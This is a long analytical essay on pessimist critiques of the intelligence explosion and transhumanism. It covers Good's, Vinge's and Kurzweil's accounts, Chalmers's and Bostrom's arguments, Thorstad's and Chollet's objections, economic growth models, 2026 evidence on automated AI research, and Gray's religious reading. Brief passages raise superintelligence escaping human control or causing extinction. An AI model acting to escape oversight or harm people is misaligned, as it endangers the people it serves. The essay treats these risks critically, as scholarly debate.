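# Pessimist critiques of the intelligence explosion and of transhumanist hopes

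## What do singularitarians expect, transhumanists hope for and pessimists deny?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change that people can no longer predict or control. Singularitarians expect it to happen and think people should act to make it go well. Transhumanism is the older and broader view that people can and should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, suffering and death. The two movements share many members, and outsiders often treat them as one.

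Singularitarians and transhumanists both have critics called pessimists, who agree with one another on very little. Some doubt that machines will ever become very intelligent. Others are sure that they will, and expect them to kill us. Still others think that even a long and happy posthuman life, the life of a successor to humans with far greater capacities, would not be worth starting. What each group denies depends on what singularitarians and transhumanists claim, and those claims vary more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

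### Three accounts of the singularity

Most later versions of the intelligence explosion argument descend from one that the British statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

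Much of Good's argument depends on the word "could". He assumed that people can build the first such machine and that each generation would find worthwhile improvements left to make, a point that later, more formal versions of the argument are meant to establish. He did answer one objection, from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to build only a machine of human intelligence, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

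Good was of two minds about the result. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Citing an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", because it might let the human race survive indefinitely or make it redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. His description of the machine has aged better. He envisaged a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability that learns from positive and negative reinforcement.

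The word "singularity", which Good did not use, goes back to John von Neumann. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had once spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, tied the word to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways such intelligence might arrive: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

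Vinge accepted Good's loop and argued that once it produces minds much faster than ours, we have to discard our models of the future. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while people solve many of them thousands of times faster by running through the possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster again would differ from us roughly as we differ from animals. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He may not have kept to this view himself, since he goes on to describe that future in some detail, with minds that share thoughts over very fast connections and can copy and merge parts of themselves.

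He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what failure would look like, which forecasters in this field seldom do. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the early 1990s might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress, and no machine would ever become aware.

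The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues from trend lines that the pace of an evolutionary process grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each unit of time, because the process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself rises. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and a new method then continues the growth. In his view, technology continues biological evolution and follows the same law. His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

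Kurzweil extends his argument from computing to technology in general. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate instead rises smoothly through each decade, the total is about 14,800. That difference hardly matters on this scale, but the conclusion depends heavily on the premise that progress doubles every decade. Computing speed per dollar can be measured, but overall progress has no agreed unit, and the doubling rests on Kurzweil's own judgement of which changes count as fundamental and how quickly they follow one another.

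Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea popular. It places the curve within a history of the universe in six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and a last epoch in which the universe "wakes up". The singularity coincides with the fifth epoch. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil, quotes his two best-known predictions, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. He repeated both dates in the 2024 sequel to his book.

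Good describes a feedback loop, Vinge a limit to prediction and Kurzweil a smooth exponential curve. One can accept any of these and reject the others. Kurzweil himself rejects Vinge's limit, because he thinks that people have enough power of abstraction to make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". An exponential quantity is finite at every date, and he grants that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so steep that it looks like a rupture to people with unimproved brains. Good's loop requires no earlier trend. It could start after decades of stagnation, once somebody built the right machine, whereas a few decades of stagnation would refute Kurzweil's law.

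The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that these senses conflict, and speakers still switch between them. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This description fits Kurzweil's sense of the word. Someone using Good's sense could accept every fact behind Altman's remark and still say that the explosion has not begun.

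### Believers, activists and enhancers

Mark Potts, writing as Mark Plus, defined a singularitarian in 1991 as a person who believes the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) gives a stricter definition, in which a singularitarian believes that the singularity is possible, that it is not mystical, that it would benefit the world and that one should work to bring it about. Kurzweil's definition is less demanding and includes anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

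Yudkowsky's career shows why the activism changed direction. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, hoping to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence does not make a mind benevolent, and he turned from building a superintelligence to working out how to make one friendly.

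Transhumanism did not initially involve machines. Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and eugenicist, named the movement in a 1957 essay. Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that Huxley was keenly interested in technological prediction, but his essay omits it and focuses on the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development". The essay's central claim is that the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself as a whole.

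The focus on technology came later. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-born futurist who renamed himself FM-2030, promised a world of limitless energy, food and joy. In California at the end of the 1980s, the philosopher Max More and his colleague Tom Morrow launched a journal and then an institute called Extropy, a name they chose as the opposite of entropy. More's 1990 definition of transhumanism, the one that lasted, keeps Huxley's idea of self-transcendence and specifies the means. It covers philosophies of life that seek to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits.

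Transhumanists commonly name three aims: a much longer life, much greater intelligence and much greater well-being. They rank these aims differently. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, cares most about ending suffering. They also disagree about the means. Farman reports a distinction between carbon-based transhumanism, which works on the living body, and silicon-based transhumanism, which looks to superintelligence and to mind uploading, the transfer or copying of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. He places the silicon-based kind at the core of the movement because he thinks the movement's main thesis is that minds consist of information. This description fits Kurzweil well, but it is a poor fit for Huxley and for any transhumanist whose hopes stop at gene therapy and an extra fifty years.

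A person can therefore hold either view without the other. A biologist who wants to abolish ageing needs no opinion about machines that design machines, and may well suspect that Good's loop would stop after a few rounds. Vinge, conversely, thought the singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, because every advance in automation brings an advantage that rivals will not give up, but he was uneasy about it. He listed physical human extinction among the possibilities and added that it might not be the scariest.

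Vinge was one of the people who did most to spread the singularitarian forecast, but he had doubts about the transhumanist hope for endless life, even in the kindest version of the singularity. He thought a mind that stayed at the same capacity for a few thousand years would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop". A mind that kept growing would escape that, but he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it had once been.

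### Four kinds of critic

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating technologies might destroy humanity and that researchers should give up the most dangerous work. He and Kurzweil often appeared together in public, Joy as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist, yet Kurzweil found that he usually ended up defending Joy. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off, Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the present rate would take only 25 calendar years. The two men disagreed about the remedy but agreed that the technology would come.

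Joy was an *outcome pessimist* about technology. An outcome pessimist about superintelligence thinks it may well come and expects it to end badly. Such a person's only reason to welcome arguments that the machines are impossible is that they would be comforting.

The *feasibility sceptic* supplies those arguments. Vinge named Roger Penrose and John Searle, who had both argued against the possibility of thinking machines. Other sceptics dispute the predicted exponential growth instead. Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book, objects that nobody can sustain such growth in practice. He argues that, if we take Kurzweil literally, a century's worth of change will soon fit into fourteen years and then into seven. If the intervals kept halving, an unlimited number of centuries' worth of change would have to fit into 28 years. Kurzweil can answer that he never claimed infinite growth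 and that each method of computing does reach its limits, but he would then need to explain why there should always be another method to replace it.

A *critic of progress* disputes the reading of history behind the forecast. The British philosopher John Gray thinks the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths, in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world. Critics of this kind deny that the past gives us reason to expect such deliverance. Their objection weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Good's, because Kurzweil's rests on a reading of the past from the first cells onward, while Good's three steps include no historical claims.

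All of these critics could agree that a long, wise and happy posthuman life would be good, but *philosophical pessimists* would not. Philosophical pessimists, such as the modern horror writer Thomas Ligotti, hold that life contains more bad than good, or is not worth starting, and that better technology does not change this. They can accept that an intelligence explosion will happen, that it will come when predicted and that the machines will be friendly, without changing their position.

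| Critic | Claim denied | What the critic can still grant |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility sceptic | It will happen | It would be good if it did |
| Critic of progress | History supports it | Such machines are possible |
| Outcome pessimist | It will go well | It is coming, and a good outcome would be worth having |
| Philosophical pessimist | It would be good even if it went well | It is coming, and people will keep control of it |

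One person can hold several of these positions at once, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. A proof that computers cannot think would not show whether life is worth living, and Ligotti's pessimism, even if well founded, gives no reason to revise Kurzweil's dates. If our models fail at the singularity, as Vinge argued, confidence that it will end badly is as hard to justify as confidence that it will end well. Vinge also suspected that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". If he was right, even philosophical pessimists, who need no forecast, have to explain why their verdict on human lives should apply to minds so unlike ours.

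## Would self-improving machines set off an intelligence explosion?

Good put his argument in so few sentences that a feasibility sceptic can hardly say which step fails. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), took it apart. He calls a machine of human-level intelligence AI and a machine of greater than human intelligence AI+. AI++ is a machine that exceeds the cleverest person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

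1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" allows centuries and "soon after" allows decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war. The philosopher Prinz (2013) thought the most serious problem with the argument was that human life may end long before any singularity. Chalmers can agree without giving up a premise, because early extinction is a defeater.

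Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that produces intelligence and that people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second premise requires what he calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can improve to make more intelligent ones. Reproduction and brain emulation both fail this test. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but becoming better at reproduction would not give them cleverer children, and a perfect emulation of a brain is only as clever as the original. The New Atlantis reported from one of his talks that Chalmers ruled out both methods and favoured simulated evolution. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, suggests ordinary programming, since all known software seems improvable. Brain emulation therefore gives the first premise its best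 support but does little for the second, so anyone who expects AI to come from copied brains needs a separate reason to expect AI+.

The third premise rests on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent better than its makers can then build a successor 10 per cent better than itself. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. If each generation lasts a month, this takes six years. If each lasts two years, it takes about a century and a half, which is too slow for most people to call an explosion.

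Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) addresses the speed directly. He writes the rate at which a machine's intelligence changes as a fraction:

rate of change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that each further unit takes less effort, I grows at a rate proportional to I squared. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that I reaches infinity in a finite time. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that, with the numbers Bostrom chose, intelligence grows a thousandfold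 within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the real rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and years. A rise that took thirty years would defeat his argument but not Chalmers's.

### Five doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad concedes more than most sceptics. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to ours, which grants most of Chalmers's first premise. But he denies that anyone has good reason to expect intelligence to grow fast for long enough afterwards to produce an explosion.

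He begins with the burden of proof. Because long runs of accelerating growth are rare, he gives an intelligence explosion a low prior probability and asks for a great deal of evidence. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then stop. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to the world's population, which implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

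Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He does not expect clever machines to escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on a step that nobody can speed up, the whole program can never run more than ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and a single slow stage holds up the rest. The fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are already about ten times the diameter of an atom, and a circuit overheats if it carries too much energy.

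Fifth, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration and found that the computing power used in each field grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

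This fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic measures of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. When a program's rating climbs steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Ord does not claim that either scale is correct. Without a reason to prefer one, Thorstad cannot use games to show that intelligence grows slowly, but Bostrom has just as much of a problem, because his equation needs a number for I.

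Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggests that their design abilities differed relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single case cannot show that returns stay high through many generations, especially a case from the first years of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, and Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. These replies seriously weaken the third premise but barely affect the second, because one step past human level does not require a long run of high returns.

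Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, feed a machine the whole Library of Congress, or give it better hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but too small to set off an intelligence explosion, since improvements to any technology come quickly at first and then slow down. The other two reasons are that one clever insight might be enough, and that a machine might cross a threshold of general reasoning and use that ability to improve itself. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hope that Bostrom is meant to defend.

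Thorstad focuses mainly on Bostrom's use of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant design effort. If so, the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity must be falling at exactly the rate that produces hyperbolic growth. Thorstad answers that transistors are not intelligence and that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

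The second correction is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. After 21 doublings, the next doubling adds about two million times as many units as the first did. Since it takes only eighteen times the effort, recalcitrance as Bostrom defines it has fallen steeply. Thorstad's answer therefore depends on the other correction, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware capacity. He is probably right about that, but without an agreed unit of intelligence, nobody can say how much more slowly.

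Thorstad's case is also stronger against the speed of the explosion than against its final result. Exponential growth can be very slow. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent and never makes its owner unimaginably rich. Thorstad notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, and he thinks most believers have something faster in mind. But twenty years is well within what Chalmers means by "soon after". To refute Chalmers, Thorstad has to show that growth would slow a great deal or stop early. His five reasons make this plausible but don't establish when it would happen.

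### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, made a different argument against the idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he denies that general intelligence exists. He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks our intelligence is currently limited by our environment rather than our brains, and that most of it is stored outside brains, in civilisation. He therefore expects intelligence to keep rising as civilisation and AI advance, but only at a linear pace. According to Mind Matters (2018), he thinks science progresses linearly too.

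Chollet's objection applies to an earlier step in the argument than Thorstad's. If there is no general intelligence, "greater than human intelligence" has no clear meaning, which casts doubt on the second premise as well as the third. Chalmers can avoid this by restating his argument in terms of a narrower ability, such as designing AI systems. The point about the environment also applies to the restated argument, because even a machine that was superb at design would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

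Yudkowsky replied within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the website of his institute, by then renamed MIRI. Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower giving its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human "from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He also pointed out that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves, so machines can gain ability quickly even if Good's loop never starts.

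The chimpanzee comparison does not settle the matter, because people did not come to dominate chimpanzees by brainpower alone. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like tools. A person who grew up without language or tools would have little advantage over a chimpanzee. Chollet's argument is persuasive for a single isolated genius, but less so for a million copies of a machine that has already read most of what civilisation wrote down, since those copies would start with much of the external store of knowledge that he says matters.

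### When each doubling pays for the next

Economists can express much of the dispute between Bostrom and Thorstad in one number. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a given amount of computing hardware. Models of this kind start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, which is at most 1 and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), so progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

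If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers they can run, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Here λ measures how much the added researchers speed up progress, and β measures how much progress slows as ideas are used up. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. The table shows three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

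| r | Growth rate after each doubling of A | First doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises by 41 per cent | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 40 months |
| 1 | Stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Halves | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Over 1,000 years |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, any number of doublings will take less than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, in total. At r = 1, growth is steadily exponential. Below 1, self-improvement continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

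Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Thorstad's second reason cannot decide the question alone, because believers can accept it and still expect an explosion if λ is larger than β. His own example, the chip industry, even supports the believers. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort, so r for chips was about 5. No explosion followed, because chips did not design chips. If artificial researchers had done the work, Thorstad would have had to rely on his third and fourth reasons, the factories and the physics, which are better reasons anyway.

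### Loops, floors and ceilings

A would become infinite at the end of the 41 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he argues that even approaching it is harder than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice people or machines have to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large those amounts become.

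A becomes infinite only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. At r = 2 in the table, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. A loop that includes months of training cannot match this pace unless each pass through it produces a great many doublings.

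Some loops are much shorter than others. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's method of printing chips takes decades, a better way of training a model takes months, and a change to the software that gives a model tools and instructions takes seconds. He expects the quick loops to stop producing gains first because they change so little of the system. In his favoured course for an explosion, progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers set, then accelerates as machines take over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress becomes exponential again at a faster rate, and it finally levels off under a ceiling.

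Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict a chaotic system. A single star supplies a limited amount of energy. The best possible silicon chip, or the best possible neural network, may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may leave out things a machine would need to learn, and a badly designed first system might stall before it reached any of these limits. The limits are a problem for anyone who assumes that an explosion ends in omniscience, but they count against Chalmers only if at least one lies below AI++, and nobody has shown where they lie.

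The table also assumes that AI already does all the research. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. He finds that if the supply of computers and human researchers stayed fixed, progress would keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improved fast enough.

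If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, however efficiently AI does the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same computers have to cover them all and no new researchers are added. Tadepalli gives each kind of improvement its own ratio, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the r in the table, provided that efficiency rises in step with A. The capability ratio is λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β), where μ measures how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A rises, and σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

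He estimates these ratios by dividing the speed of each kind of progress by the growth of research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and efficiency about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency ratio is therefore 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability ratio is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion.

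Suppose r is exactly 1.07 and capability is no obstacle. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next two doublings take 11.5 and 11 months. Ten doublings take a little over eight years, compared with ten years at r = 1, and the total time for infinitely many doublings converges to more than 22 years. An explosion in the mathematical sense could therefore look like ordinary exponential progress for most of a decade. Believers who expect something dramatic need to show that r is well above 1, not just above it.

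The efficiency figure is also the one researchers know least about. Tadepalli pools four estimates of it. One, based on the fall in the price of running models at a fixed level of performance, gives a ratio of about 1.36. Another, from a study that retrained older designs and counted only gains that do not depend on model size, gives about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion in his model. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

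His model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which could prevent an explosion in cases where he finds one. It also leaves out full automation and most of the benefit of machines with better research judgement than any person, which could produce an explosion in cases where he finds none. Tom Cunningham and colleagues made the same distinction between capability and efficiency in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (September 2026). Tadepalli says they focus on directly measuring how strongly the parts of the feedback loop respond to one another. Their approach needs fewer assumptions than his but makes less use of historical data.

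### The record to late 2026

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years of effort had produced "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. He also claimed that every experiment on self-improvement had shown modest gains for one or two cycles and then a plateau. As evidence of diminishing returns, he cited spending on AI research, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. That comparison proves little, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

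The claim about plateaus has held up in part. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, three-quarters of them posted in 2026. Nearly all describe what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard such as a set of software tests. Chen and colleagues describe this process as convergent, so one should expect a plateau. Results are worse without outside feedback, and language models that try to correct their own reasoning sometimes produce poorer answers. Self-improvement was found to work best where a reliable check exists, as in mathematics and programming. Systems that also rewrite their own standard of success, which are closer to what Good's argument needs, are rare in this literature.

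Even so, El Louadi wrote as if a machine had to improve itself alone, but the loop that companies now run includes people. Chen and colleagues note that systems such as AlphaEvolve discover algorithms that become part of the infrastructure used to develop AI. A plateau in a closed experiment is weak evidence about a loop in which human researchers change the standard whenever progress stalls.

Thorstad invited believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. The best candidate appeared after he wrote. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 release, this *time horizon* was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), although a correction in March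 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Tadepalli cites doubling times from the January release of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023.

Faster doubling of time horizons could mark the start of an explosion, or it could result from higher spending. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If that estimate is right, the horizon would have doubled about every 285 days with computing power held fixed. Staff numbers also grew fast throughout, so the trend cannot show that AI itself was driving progress.

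METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and it does not trust time horizons above that. By May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached at least 16 hours. Ord adds that a time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between a machine's failures. A machine with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at routine computer work but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

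Evidence from inside the companies bears more directly on Good's loop, although outsiders cannot check most of it. Chen and colleagues repeat Anthropic's statement that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing over 80 per cent of the code it merged, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic has since tried to measure how far AI has automated all of its research on models. According to Tadepalli, its staff divided this research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spent on it and rated how automated it was. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has published only the totals.

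The company has also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are consistent, for the reason Thorstad gives when he discusses bottlenecks. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace in this way would require half of the work to take no time. Believers can reply that a share that rises from 1 to 26 per cent in six months will soon pass half, though sceptics can point out that the remaining tasks are the hard ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam takes the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

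People who build these systems disagree along similar lines. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with each of 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible constraint.

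Fifteen of the researchers distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected deciding to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. A scientist at one of the companies thought the threshold was whether a model can judge its own answers, and that models had only recently begun to do so. Both remarks are consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings about reliable checks.

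Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections prove false, while sceptics said that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The sample cannot show who is right or even how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place several months before February 2026, when Claude still led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, so neither group had seen the later rise in that share.

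## Is belief in the singularity a form of religion?

Some critics doubt that people expect a singularity because of the evidence, an assumption behind arguments about growth rates and bottlenecks. They see the singularity as an old religious hope that history will end, death will be overcome and the faithful will go on to a better world, and they think the graphs of computing speed only make that hope look modern. John Gray has made the case most fully, in a book and several magazine essays.

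### Gray's case

Gray's essay on Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books starts with *Transcend*, a manual of diet, exercise and supplements that Kurzweil wrote with Terry Grossman. Kurzweil and Grossman promise that readers who keep up with medical progress can live long enough to live forever. Gray finds a religious precedent for each of the larger ideas behind that promise. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern of information that can leave its brain, much as Platonists and some Christians thought of a human being as a spark of consciousness in a mortal body. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected matter to grow ever more conscious until the universe became a single self-aware being, and Kurzweil predicts almost the same outcome for the last of his epochs.

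Gray sees no sign that Kurzweil knew of these thinkers. But Kurzweil writes that evolution "moves inexorably toward this conception of God", so the religious reading comes partly from Kurzweil himself.

The same hopes had already appeared among people who considered themselves scientific. J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. He imagined human brains housed in cylinders and wired together to exchange thoughts without speech. Their descendants would lose their bodies altogether and become "masses of atoms in space communicating by radiation".

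Some Bolsheviks tried to act on such ideas. In a 2017 New Statesman article, Gray describes the cosmists, who drew on the Russian Orthodox mystic Nikolai Fedorov and saw space travel as a path to immortality. Their slogan in 1920 was "Dead of the world, unite!" The rocket engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky looked forward to the perfection of man and "the liquidation of all imperfect forms of life". When Lenin died in 1924, officials who also believed that science could conquer death tried to preserve his body by refrigeration, and embalmed it when that failed.

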